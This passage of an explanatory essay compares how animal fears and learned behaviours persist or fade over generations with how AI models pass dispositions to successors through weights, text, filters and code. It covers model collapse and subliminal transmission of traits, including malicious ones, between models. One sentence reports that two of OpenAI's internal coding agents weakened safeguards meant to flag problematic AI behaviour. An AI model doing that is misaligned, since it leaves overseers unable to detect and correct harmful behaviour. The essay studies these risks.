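The simplest model has one gene with two variants, wary and bold, and offspring always inherit their parent's variant. Suppose that being wary reduces an animal's fitness by a fraction *c*. The odds that an animal is wary then shrink by the same factor in every generation:

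odds after *t* generations = starting odds × (1 − *c*)*ᵗ*

Suppose that 90% of the founders were wary, which is odds of 9 to 1, and that 10% of the quolls were wary 13 generations later, which is odds of 1 to 9. (These percentages are only illustrative.) The odds have fallen by a factor of 81, so (1 − *c*)¹³ must equal 1/81, and *c* is about 0.29. A wary quoll would have had to leave 29% fewer offspring than a bold one, generation after generation. Smaller costs have much slower effects:

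| Cost of being wary | Still wary after 13 generations | Generations to fall from 90% to 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 89% | 437 |
| 5% | 82% | 86 |
| 10% | 70% | 42 |
| 20% | 33% | 20 |
| 28.7% | 10% | 13 |

The share of wary animals falls at an uneven rate because selection needs variation to act on. If wary animals leave 29% fewer offspring than the others, their share drops by only three or four percentage points in the first generation, when nearly all animals are wary, but by more than eight when the population is evenly split.

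Many genes probably affect wariness, so it may be a threshold trait like the missing vein in Waddington's flies. The average liability would then have had to shift about 2.6 standard deviations in 13 generations. Waddington's selected line shifted about 1.8 between generations 3 and 16, even though he chose every parent and part of the change came from better-timed heating. On either model, selection on the island would have had to be about as strong as a breeder's selection.

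Jolly and Phillips suggest that, with no predators to limit them, the quolls multiplied until they had to compete for food. An animal that hides, hesitates over unfamiliar things or keeps looking up from its meal would then get less to eat than its neighbours. In that case, selection would have acted against wariness rather than merely ceasing to maintain it. The population history fits this explanation. *Demographic evaluation of translocating the threatened northern quoll to two Australian islands* estimates that the number of females on Astell peaked at 3,640 in 2006 and had fallen to 2,193 by 2014. Survival and body condition worsened after the peak.

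But the same history means wariness must have reduced fitness by more. If food was plentiful until 2006 or 2007, competition had only nine or ten generations to act, so wariness would have had to reduce fitness by 36% to 39% in each of them.

An aversion specific to dingo scent is also unlikely to have caused such a disadvantage, because a quoll on an island without dingoes never smells one. Selection would have had to act on general wariness, and the response to dingoes would have declined along with it. Something similar may have happened to woylies, small hopping marsupials. Harrison, Phillips and colleagues (2024), in *Sustained predation pressure may prevent the loss of anti‐predator traits*, found that woylies from a reserve without predatory mammals took more peanuts than neighbouring woylies outside it, both from feeding stations that smelled of fox and from stations that did not.

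Thirteen generations is fast, but not unheard of. In *Evolutionary dynamics in the Anthropocene*, Geffroy, Sadoul and colleagues (2020) combined studies of many species and estimated that defences against predators reach their lowest level after about 30 generations of domestication and about 90 of living in cities. But people breed domestic animals for docility, and city animals probably learned some of the change. In a slower case cited by Rayner and colleagues, impala, wildebeest and warthogs still responded to recorded lion calls after up to 20 generations without lions.

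### Could the founders have been bolder?

The island quolls might have differed from other quolls from the start because of a founder effect, which occurs when the few individuals that start a population happen to be unrepresentative. Astell's founders were 11 males and 34 females (Rankmore, Griffiths and colleagues, 2008, *Island translocation of the northern quoll Dasyurus hallucatus as a conservation response*).

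Chance would not have made much difference in the one-gene model. If 90% of mainland quolls were wary, a random sample of 45 would almost always include at least 35 wary animals. Even with only 35 wary founders, wariness would have had to reduce fitness by about 23% per generation to explain the decline. The population also grew too quickly for much genetic drift, and Rankmore and colleagues report only a modest loss of genetic diversity after three generations.

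A biased sample is a more serious possibility. The founders were all animals that had walked into traps, which bold quolls may do more readily, and many came from the rural edge of the city of Darwin. If only half of them were wary, a fitness disadvantage of about 16% would be enough to explain the loss of wariness. That is still strong selection, but it is more plausible than 29%.

The government moved 19 other quolls to Pobassoo Island in the same year, and testing their descendants could help settle this. If those descendants also ignored dingo scent, chance would be a poor explanation for both losses, just as it was for fruit flies that evolved the same way in ten separate populations. A shared bias in how people caught the founders could still explain both. The best evidence would come from measuring the founders' own wariness, but it is too late to do that now.

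### How quickly does an unused fear decay?

While a danger lasts, mutation keeps damaging the genes for a useful fear and selection keeps removing the damaged copies. The population settles where these two processes cancel out, which biologists call mutation–selection balance. In the simplest case, with one copy of the gene per animal, the share of damaged copies at the balance is roughly

*q* ≈ *u*/*s*

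where *u* is the chance per generation that a mutation breaks the gene, and *s* is the fraction of fitness that an animal loses if its copy is broken. If *u* is one in 100,000 and fearless animals leave 10% fewer offspring, about one animal in 10,000 will be fearless.

When the predator disappears, *s* falls to zero and nothing removes the damaged copies. If the fear is also free to keep, the expected share of intact copies after *t* generations is (1 − *u*)*ᵗ*. For a species that breeds once a year, the numbers of generations in the first column correspond roughly to the quolls, the two estimates for the California squirrels and the Arctic squirrels:

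| Generations without the danger | *u* = 1 in 10,000 | *u* = 1 in 100,000 | *u* = 1 in a million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.999% |
| 70,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 93% |
| 300,000 | 0% | 5% | 74% |
| 3 million | 0% | 0% | 5% |

Mutation cannot explain the quolls' loss at any of these rates. A rate of one in a million would fit both kinds of squirrel well and is reasonable for breaking a single gene. But recognising a snake and responding to it must depend on many genes, any of which a mutation could break, so the true rate should be higher. If those genes did nothing else, the defence should have decayed at Lake Tahoe by now, which suggests that something still maintains at least some of them.

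Chance can also overwhelm selection. A common rule of thumb is that drift outweighs selection when

*s* < 1/(2*Nₑ*)

Here *s* is the advantage or disadvantage of a variant, and *Nₑ* is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would drift at the same rate. It is usually smaller than the head count, especially if one sex is scarce. Astell's 45 founders had an effective size of about 33 by the standard formula for an uneven sex ratio, so at first drift would have outweighed any disadvantage below about 1.5%. With an effective size of 1,000, that threshold falls to 0.05%. A 10% disadvantage would easily outweigh drift in both cases, which is another reason to doubt that chance alone made the quolls fearless.

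### A simulation with virtual wallabies

Blumstein, Bitton and DaVeiga (2006), in *How does the presence of predators influence the persistence of antipredator behavior?*, studied several of these influences together in a computer simulation:

1. They trained a small neural network to classify simple pictures as birds of prey, harmless birds, predatory mammals or harmless mammals.
2. They copied the network's connection strengths into the "genomes" of 30 virtual wallabies, which did no further learning.
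3. The wallabies searched for food in a meadow and fled from anything that they classified as a predator. Fleeing used up energy, and a wallaby could starve.
4. Survivors with more energy left more offspring, whose genomes could mutate.
5. After 500 generations, Blumstein and colleagues examined how well the wallabies had recognised predators over the whole run. They compared runs with both kinds of predator, one kind or neither, and also varied the mutation rate, the cost of fleeing and the predators' speed.

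The mutation rate mattered most, accounting for 17% to 29% of the variation in the results left after setting aside the other factors. The penalty for fleeing accounted for about 2% to 4%. Removing all the predators made recognition more variable, as expected if selection had relaxed, but did not significantly change its average level.

The exact percentages depend on settings that Blumstein and colleagues chose so that some wallabies would always survive, not to match real animals. Both mutation rates were very high by biological standards, and genetic drift is strong in a population of 30. The effect of the penalty for fleeing is more informative. The wallabies also fled from harmless animals they had misclassified, and incurred the penalty whether or not there were any predators. An unused fear is therefore harmless to keep only if false alarms are rare. Snake-like sticks probably waste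 little of a squirrel's time, but a quoll that is nervous about everything unfamiliar might have false alarms every night.

Mutation can also limit what selection can maintain. In trial runs with too much mutation, the wallabies lost all ability to recognise predators, and they did not regain it at any penalty for fleeing that Blumstein and colleagues tried. Harris describes a related effect, "survival of the flattest". When mutation is frequent, a population can do better with a less effective design that still works after small changes than with an excellent design that almost any change would ruin. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this.

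### Can one predator preserve the fear of another?

Blumstein had earlier proposed the multipredator hypothesis, which holds that a single predator may be enough to maintain defences against others that have gone, because defences often work only in combination. A young antelope that hides from predators needs both camouflage and the habit of keeping still, so selection by any predator that hunts by sight would maintain both. Tammar wallabies, on which the simulation was loosely based, seem to fit the hypothesis, since Lahti and colleagues report that even one remaining predator can maintain their defences. The simulation partly supported the hypothesis. Ground predators helped preserve the recognition of birds of prey, but birds of prey did not help preserve the recognition of ground predators.

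Harrison and colleagues' study of woylies is a more direct test. Perup, the reserve where woylies had become less wary, has no predatory mammals. A second reserve, at Dryandra, keeps out foxes and cats but contains chuditch, a species of quoll that hunts woylies. The researchers compared woylies in each reserve with those in nearby unfenced forest. At Perup, woylies inside the fence weighed 1,225 grams on average, against 1,440 outside, and were much calmer when people handled them. On the researchers' agitation scale, the difference between woylies outside and inside the fence was about 2.7 points at Perup but only 0.3 at Dryandra.

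The chuditch may not explain the difference between the reserves, because Dryandra's is six years younger and its woylies have had less time to change. The comparison also covers only two reserves and cannot separate evolution from individual learning. Perup still had predatory birds and reptiles, which evidently did not keep its woylies wary. If the multipredator hypothesis is right, the remaining predator probably has to hunt in a similar way to the missing ones to preserve that wariness.

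*What Need for Speed?*, a 2025 study, found a similar gradation in island lizards, which sprint fastest on islands with predatory mammals, slower where there are only other kinds of predators, and slowest where there are none. Most of these islands had been separate for 1,000 to 10,000 years. Sprinting helps against almost anything that chases lizards, so a substitute predator can maintain it more easily than a response to one particular animal. Arctic ground squirrels still face foxes and eagles, but those predators did not preserve the squirrels' specific response to snakes.

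The quolls' loss of fear is compatible with the hypothesis because they had almost no predators left. Astell had a few birds of prey, but they hunt by day and quolls are active at night. Blumstein, who was not involved in that study, said in The Scientist's *After Relocation, an Endangered Species Stops Avoiding Predator Scents* that it showed "pretty convincingly" what losing all predators for a few generations can do.

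### What predicts that a fear will last

A fear is most likely to last if it places no burden on the animal when the danger is absent. The Tahoe squirrels are good evidence for this because they have almost completely lost another defence, their resistance to rattlesnake venom, over the same period and in the same population. Resistance is part of the squirrel's physiology all the time, whereas throwing sand at snakes takes no effort until a snake appears. Lahti and colleagues give a clearer example of a constant burden in mosquitoes. One form of insecticide resistance depends on an altered enzyme that works less well in the nervous system, so resistant mosquitoes are often at a disadvantage where nobody sprays.

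Rayner and colleagues list many other behaviours that have outlasted the associated body parts. On Santa Catalina Island in Mexico, for example, rattlesnakes with only a remnant of a rattle still shake their tails at people. Rayner and colleagues caution that nobody has yet quantitatively compared how long behaviours and bodily traits persist. Researchers may also be more likely to notice and publish the surprising cases.

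A fear is also more likely to last if it shares genes or brain circuits with something the animal still needs. Lahti and colleagues call this "buttressing pleiotropy" (pleiotropy means that one gene affects several traits). A mutation that damaged a squirrel's ability to recognise snakes might also damage its eyesight, and selection would remove the mutation because of the harm to eyesight. This could explain why the defence has outlasted its usefulness, though Lahti and colleagues say nobody has demonstrated the effect directly in a natural population.

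Sharing genes with other traits can also cause a trait to be lost. In Mexican cavefish, stronger signalling by one gene produces more taste buds, which are useful in the dark, but also makes the eyes degenerate. The quolls may have lost their fear of dingoes in a similar way, if it depended on a general caution that had become a handicap. When a fear shares genes with other traits, its survival depends on whether selection now favours those traits.

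Remaining danger preserves a fear more dependably than either of these, because it makes the fear itself useful. The benefit can be small if the population is large. An advantage of 0.1% is enough to outweigh drift in a population with an effective size of 10,000, but not in one of 100. However, selection also eliminates a slightly harmful fear more reliably in a large population. A large population therefore helps a fear last only if the fear is still useful or if drift is the main threat to it.

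Where a fear neither helps nor harms an animal, its survival depends mostly on a low mutation rate. Migration can also preserve or weaken a fear. Squirrels that arrive from places with snakes could replace damaged genes with intact ones, while squirrels from places without snakes could bring in damaged genes. After people cleaned up cadmium pollution at one site, the worms there lost their resistance within 9 to 18 generations. Lahti and colleagues suspect that non-resistant worms from outside sped up the loss.

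These factors explain known cases better than they predict new ones. Lahti and colleagues point out that biologists have rarely measured how much an unused trait reduces fitness, and often do not know when the danger ended. To make a forecast for the quolls in 2003, biologists would have needed to know how much caution reduced fitness on a crowded island and how much the fear of dingoes depended on that caution.

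## What survives when each generation learns from the one before?

Carrete and Tella's captive-born cage birds did not fear hawks, probably because they never had a chance to learn to. In zebra finches, a learned behaviour can recover after one generation has had no chance to learn it. A young male normally learns his song by imitating an adult male. If he grows up without hearing one, he still sings, but some syllables last too long, others stutter, and the rhythm is irregular. Other young males readily imitate this abnormal song.

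Fehér, Wang and colleagues (2009), in *De novo establishment of wild-type song culture in the zebra finch*, used such birds to start new chains of teaching. They kept 17 males with their mothers until day 29 after hatching, then alone until at least day 120. Some of these isolates then tutored 13 unrelated young males, one at a time, in soundproof chambers. Four of the pupils later became tutors, and the chains continued for two to five generations, with eight more pupils. For comparison, they also recorded 52 males from normal colonies.

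The pupils copied nearly every syllable, but not exactly. They matched the length of syllables shorter than about 230 milliseconds and shortened longer ones. For example, one syllable lasted 367 milliseconds on average in the tutor's song and 243 in the pupil's. If a single syllable dominated the tutor's song, the pupil reduced its share to 20–30%, which is within the normal range. Twelve of the 13 pupils sang more normally than their tutors on at least one of three measures, and ten did so on all three. Random copying errors would instead have made some songs more abnormal and others less so.

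The average scores below each combine many acoustic features, so only differences within a row are meaningful:

| Measure | Isolates | Their pupils | Later pupils | Normal males |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound quality at each instant | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.03 | −0.4 |
| How long a sound stays the same | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.02 | −0.3 |
| Rhythm | 4.1 | 2.2 | 1.4 | −2 |

The first pupils closed more than half of the gap on the first two measures, and later pupils about three-quarters. Rhythm recovered less than halfway. Fehér and colleagues conclude that song moves back towards the wild type in three to four generations. The evidence is stronger for the large first step than for later changes, because first and later pupils differed significantly only on the second measure. The researchers also let one isolate breed with three females in a soundproofed refrigerator, and his descendants' songs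 moved towards the wild type too.

The finches recovered the general form of their species' song, but not any particular song. That difference matters for the regent honeyeater, a critically endangered Australian songbird. According to *Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird*, only two males in the zoo population, both of wild origin, still sang the typical song of the Blue Mountains. In the first year of an experiment to restore the song, no young male learned it from recordings or from a live tutor in a large group. After the zoos changed their methods, 32 males, 42% of those in the zoos, came to sing it. An inherited bias can restore species-typical features even when the teacher gets them wrong, but a local tradition still needs accurate teachers.

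### Why a chain can forget its first teacher

The finch experiment is a case of iterated learning, a chain in which each learner learns from data produced by the previous one. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends up if every learner follows Bayes' rule. Each learner starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis and updates it using the data to get a posterior probability. The learner then adopts one hypothesis by sampling, which means choosing at random according to the posterior probabilities. After enough generations, the chance that a learner holds a given hypothesis equals that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever the first teacher knew.

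The proof is short. Write *P*(*h*) for the prior of hypothesis *h*, and *P*(*d*|*h*) for the chance that someone who holds *h* produces data *d*. Suppose that the current generation already holds hypotheses in proportion to the prior. The chance that the next learner sees *d* is then

*P*(*d*) = Σ*ₕ* *P*(*d*|*h*) *P*(*h*)

The chance that this learner adopts *h* is the posterior, averaged over everything the learner might see. By Bayes' rule, that is

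Σ*_d* *P*(*h*|*d*) *P*(*d*) = Σ*_d* *P*(*d*|*h*) *P*(*h*) = *P*(*h*)

The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible data add up to one. So a chain that reaches the prior stays there. The chain also reaches the prior from any starting point, as long as every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other. The first teacher's data enter the chain only once, but the prior affects every generation.

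For example, suppose learners are unsure whether the past tense of "wring" is "wringed" or "wrung". Their prior gives a probability of 0.8 to the regular form, "wringed", and 0.2 to "wrung". Each learner hears the verb once from the previous learner, who uses their own preferred form 90% of the time.

1. A learner who hears "wringed" gives it a posterior of 0.72/0.74, or 97%. A learner who hears "wrung" still gives "wringed" 0.08/0.26, or 31%.
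2. If the teacher prefers "wrung", the learner adopts "wringed" with probability 0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × 0.97, or 37%.
3. If the teacher prefers "wringed", the learner adopts it with probability 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.31, or 91%.
4. Start many chains with a teacher who prefers "wrung". After one generation, 37% of them have switched to "wringed". After two, the share is 0.37 × 0.91 + 0.63 × 0.37, or 57%. After three it is 68%, and it settles at 80%.

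If speakers never made mistakes, every learner would adopt the teacher's form and "wrung" would last forever. The first teacher's influence disappears over the generations only because learners receive imperfect data.

### When the prior does not have the last word

Several changes to the example produce different outcomes:

| What each learner does | "Wringed" after 1 generation | After 3 | After 10 | Settles at |
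| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Samples after hearing the verb once | 37% | 68% | 80% | 80% |
| Samples after hearing it three times | 11% | 28% | 61% | 80% |
| Picks the likelier form after hearing it once | 10% | 24% | 45% | 50% |
| The same, but speakers use their own form only 70% of the time | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Samples after hearing it once from the previous learner and once from an outsider who prefers "wrung" | 19% | 36% | 43% | 43% |

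Giving each learner more data slows the chain but doesn't affect where it ends, unlike having each learner pick the likelier form. When speakers are 90% reliable, learners who pick this way adopt whatever they hear, so the prior has no effect. When speakers are only 70% reliable, hearing "wrung" once isn't enough to overcome an 80% prior preference for "wringed", so everyone adopts "wringed". Griffiths and Kalish note that the usual way of training neural networks can be interpreted as picking the likeliest hypothesis, so chains of AI models need not simply reproduce their priors.

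Outside data keep the chain from returning to the prior. With one outside observation per generation, "wringed" settles at 43%, and with five, at about 2%. But learners would still do better without the predecessor's evidence. A learner who heard only the outsider would adopt "wrung" 63% of the time, compared with 57% in the chain. Learners count the prior they share with the predecessor twice, because they treat the predecessor's choice as independent evidence although it already reflects that prior.

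The theorem also assumes that all learners have the same prior. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* describes work by Navarro and colleagues in which chains of learners with different biases ended up expressing the stronger ones.

### A chain of people

*The Effects of Cultural Transmission Are Modulated by the Amount of Information* (Griffiths, Lewandowsky and Kalish, 2013) used 135 people in 15 "families" to test the prediction about the amount of data. Each person saw horizontal bars, guessed the matching height on a vertical slider, and then saw the correct answer. For the first person in each family, longer bars went with lower heights, though people find the opposite rule easier to learn. Each person then answered 40 test questions without feedback, and some or all of these answers became the next person's lessons. A family stopped when someone's answers clearly followed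 the easier rule, or after 11 generations.

In five families, each person had only four lessons, and all five switched to the easier rule, after ten, five, one, six and three generations. In the other ten, each person had 40 lessons, and only four families switched. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the theory. In an earlier experiment that the researchers cite, 28 of 32 families also ended with the easier rule, whatever rule the first person had learned.

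The switches were sudden, whereas a smooth prior should have made the answers change gradually. Griffiths and colleagues take this to mean that people's prior has separate peaks, probably one for each rule. If so, a family can follow the original rule for many generations and then abandon it in a single generation, so a long period of stability is weak evidence that a learned disposition will last.

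### Weak biases with strong effects

*Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language* (Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, 2006) showed that even a behaviour which always emerges from such chains does not require a strong inborn bias. Its model used tiny languages with four meanings, each of which belonged to one of four classes. A language was fully regular if all its meanings shared a class. The prior made any particular fully regular language only 1.7 times as likely as any particular fully irregular one. When learners picked the most likely language after ten examples, that ratio rose to more than 4,000 in the long run. Fully regular languages made up about 2% of the prior but 58% of the long-run outcome, and 84% when learners received only three examples.

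People seem to amplify weak biases too. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes two experiments in which unpredictable variation gradually disappeared from an artificial language, although each learner had only a weak bias against it.

Thompson, Kirby and Smith (2016) argue in *Culture Shapes the Evolution of Cognition* that if culture turns a weak bias into a universal behaviour, there is little selection for a strong one. Suppose that learners pick the form they think likelier and that speakers are 70% reliable. A prior of 0.75 for "wringed" and a prior of 0.99 both lead everyone to say "wringed". Selection acts on what people say, so it cannot favour the stronger prior. Learners with the weaker prior are more flexible, though, because they switch after hearing "wrung" twice in a row, while those with the stronger prior need to hear it six times.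 Thompson and colleagues therefore recommend assuming weak biases by default wherever culture is involved.

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, quick learning similarly weakened selection on the last few genes. *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (2007), a later paper with the same title as Dowman's, adds that genes for the strength of a bias can drift once culture shields them from selection.

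This argument depends on how people learn. If they sample, the population's behaviour reflects the strength of the bias exactly, so selection can act on it. Experiments with artificial languages suggest that people instead amplify the bias, at least for language. If they do, the same behaviour in every generation does not show that the disposition would be hard to change.

### What happened when models trained on their own output

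Developers increasingly train language models on text that earlier models wrote. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known by showing that models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output lose the rare parts of the original data and eventually degenerate. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes this mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real data, as one would expect when each model learns only from the one before.

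Later work found that the outcome depends on whether developers keep the real data. If each model trains only on its predecessor's output, the share of real data falls to zero immediately. If developers instead add each model's output to all the earlier data, in batches the same size as the original real data, a tenth of the total is still real after nine rounds. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that under standard statistical assumptions, accumulating data in this way can prevent collapse even as the real share approaches zero, provided each round contains enough samples. The number needed grows only slowly with the number of rounds. The paper also constructs artificial cases that break the assumptions, in which collapse happens arbitrarily quickly.

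Fresh real data also help. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) derives a threshold for how much weight new real data must have in each round to prevent collapse. For simple distributions over a list of possible outcomes, *Model non-collapse* (2025) finds that collapse does not occur as long as the chance of drawing a real sample does not shrink to zero.

Other results seem much more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Part of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means, because a model that stops improving is not necessarily getting worse. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) argues that some conditions proved sufficient for avoiding collapse are not necessary, so failing to meet them does not make collapse inevitable. The "wring" example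 also has an in-between outcome, since the outside speaker keeps the chain well away from the prior but learners still do worse than they would without their predecessor.

### Chains that bring out a model's biases

For a disposition, the direction in which a chain moves matters more than how much information it loses through collapse. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik with 300 generations of ten small neural networks each. The networks learned quantifiers, words such as "some" and "most". Most simple quantifiers in human languages are monotone. For instance, "at least three" stays true of a group when the group grows, whereas "an even number of" can become false. Individual networks learn monotone quantifiers more easily. The chains began with random quantifiers, which became almost perfectly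 monotone across many settings.

Researchers have also used iterated learning to measure what language models assume about proportions and everyday quantities. They give the model an observation, generate a new observation from its answer, and repeat until the answers settle. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines a weakness of this method. The answers approximate the model's prior if it samples from its posterior, but they could settle somewhere else if it always gives its best answer.

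*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports the most detailed chains with language models, using the seven-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral for ten generations. In each generation, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original pretrained model on them. Only text passed from one generation to the next, and every learner in a chain started with the same biases from pretraining.

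Among 200 English verbs, the share of regular forms rose steadily from 62% to 87% in the LLaMA-2 chains. "Wrung" became "wringed" by the third generation, while "went" still appeared in 94% of the relevant contexts in the tenth. Rarer sentence patterns also disappeared sooner. The rarest quarter kept 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter, and rhetorical questions were among the first to disappear.

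Guo and colleagues also tested whether the starting text matters in the long run. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Chains that began with ordinary text scored 0.41 at first, 0.47 after three generations and 0.31 after ten. Chains that began with artificial, perfectly regular text went from 0.52 to 0.54 to 0.33. The similar final scores fit the theory that the learner's bias eventually outweighs the first teacher's influence. But the ordinary-text chains may not have settled, because their score was still falling between generation seven, when it was 0.38, and generation ten, when it was 0.31. The scores also rose before they fell, whereas a 2024 proof by Ren and colleagues predicts that self-training amplifies a model's biases steadily. Guo and colleagues describe the link between their work and Bayesian theory as a correspondence, not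 a mathematical equivalence.

The studies of these chains did not measure honesty or refusals. If refusals of dangerous requests behave like rare verb forms, they should disappear early unless pretraining already favours them or the data contain many examples. Refusals may also be transmitted without visible examples, because models can pick up traits from apparently unrelated data, an effect called subliminal learning.

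Discarding some passages helped only if the choice was informed. When Guo and colleagues kept a random 70% in each generation, the consistency score ended at 0.33, about the same as with no filter. When a larger model kept the best 70%, judging whether the passages were coherent and conveyed usable information, the score was 0.48 after ten generations. The larger model brought in information from outside the chain, much like the outside speaker in the "wring" example. The filter also reduced the loss of irregular verbs from 43% to 15%, although it did not score verb forms directly. But such a filter might not protect refusals, since a clear and accurate answer to a dangerous question could score as well as a refusal.

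## What does an AI model pass on to a successor it helps to train?

In Guo and colleagues' chains, models passed on only text, and people ran every step. At AI companies, models now do far more of the work of making their successors. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its coding agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone.

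*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's research agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. People still set priorities and decided which ideas to pursue and whether to release a model. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed needed at least one human intervention.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions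 to the most important parts of training on its own. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than twice the work. Progress also depends on computing power, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the work has to increase by a factor of four to nine. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, guesses that the factor is now about ten, because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first.

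### Five routes from one model to the next

A model can influence its successor in at least five ways:

| Route | What the successor can receive exactly | What it must learn for itself | Closest biological process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Every number, if the two models have the same design | Nothing at first | Cloning, but with everything the parent learned |
| Text that the earlier model writes | The words | The disposition behind the words | Imitation, as in zebra finch song |
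| Judgements used as filters or rewards | The scores | The behaviour that scores well | Selective breeding (filters) or conditioning (rewards) |
| Written principles | The document | How to apply it | Human traditions that rely on writing |
| Research and code | The programs | Whatever training with those programs teaches | Inheriting an altered environment, such as a beaver's dam |

If a developer copies the old weights and continues training, the new model starts with every disposition of the old one, including those that nobody has noticed. Unlike inheritance in Waddington's flies, this inheritance is Lamarckian, because the weights contain everything the old model learned. But a successor with a different design usually can't use the old weights, and Gong and colleagues warn that further fine-tuning may add an ability while making refusals less reliable.

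Judgements carry much less information. A pass-or-fail verdict contains at most one bit, so it can reinforce behaviour the successor already shows occasionally, but it can't demonstrate anything new. Gong and colleagues point out that if a developer updates the judge using outputs it selected earlier, the judge's blind spots may grow with each round.

Written principles have the opposite weakness. A developer can give the same document to many generations unchanged, but each new model has to learn from scratch what "honest" requires in a given case. Similarly, young regent honeyeaters at first learned nothing from accurate recordings of the Blue Mountains song.

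Code affects a successor by changing the conditions under which it learns, much as eating insects seems to have affected whether the squirrel monkeys feared snakes. Anthropic's leadership estimates that Claude writes more than 90% of the company's code, including scripts and experiments, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Such code can determine which examples a new model sees and which warnings reach a human. EconoTimes reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. If nobody had noticed, later models could have developed under weaker checks without inheriting any trait from those agents.

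Researchers have learned most about the text route, where a successor can apparently acquire traits that no reader would find in the text.

### A preference for owls, carried by numbers

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which *Nature* published in 2026. Their basic experiment has four steps:

1. Instruct a model to love owls. This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
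3. Fine-tune a copy of the original model, without the instruction about owls, on the remaining lists. This copy is the student.
4. Ask the student, in many different wordings, to name its favourite animal.

Before training, the student chose owls 12% of the time. Afterwards it chose them more than 60% of the time.

Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction did not come to prefer owls, so training on numbers does not have this effect in general. Showing a model the owl-loving teacher's numbers in its prompt, without training on them, did not produce the preference either, so the numbers don't seem to contain a message that a model can read. More worrying traits can also be passed on. When the teacher had become broadly malicious through earlier training on insecure code, its students gave malicious answers far more often than control students, even after the researchers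 removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. The two need to share a starting point, and a short piece of mathematics shows why. Suppose that both begin with the same weights, and that training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount *a*. For any input, let *J* be the table of how strongly each output depends on each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Ja*. If the student takes one small training step to reduce that difference, its weights change by

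*b* = *η* *J*ᵀ*Ja*

where *η* is the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is

*a* · *b* = *η* |*Ja*|² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction, whatever the input. If the teacher's step made the teacher better at some task, a small enough step by the student will generally make the student better at that task too, and at worst will have no effect to a first approximation.

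For example, suppose a model has two weights, multiplies each by its own input and adds the results. Training raises the teacher's first weight by 0.1. On the input (1, 1), the teacher's output is now 0.1 higher than the student's, and the student can close the gap by raising both weights by 0.05. On the input (1, 0), which the student has never seen, its output then rises by 0.05, half as much as the teacher's.

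Which weights in a large network affect a given behaviour depends on their starting values. A student that starts from different values than the teacher can therefore learn to match the teacher's numbers without changing the weights that affect what it says about owls. But the theorem covers only one small step, and the overlap may be tiny, so it doesn't predict which traits will transfer or how strongly. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, whereas the owl teacher was only given an instruction.

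Nothing in animal learning closely resembles this. It is as if a young finch that copied his tutor's song also acquired the tutor's taste in seeds.

### Gemini's hereditary traits

Companies don't train their models on lists of numbers, so it matters whether ordinary training data also passes on traits. In posts published in June 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind investigated this in Gemini, Google's main family of models.

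*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (Google DeepMind) investigates which stage of training gives Gemini its safety-relevant tendencies. The researchers took two Gemini models that had only been pretrained and gave them supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on Gemini's usual examples, without any reinforcement learning. In tests of refusals, cheating and ethical dilemmas, these models behaved very similarly to the released versions. One reader of Google DeepMind's post suggested that the company's reinforcement learning for safety might be ineffective. The researchers don't claim that the result holds for other companies' models, but example answers evidently matter a great deal in Gemini.

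If those answers teach a bad habit, the obvious remedy is to delete the ones that show it. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that this often works surprisingly badly. The post examines three "hereditary traits":

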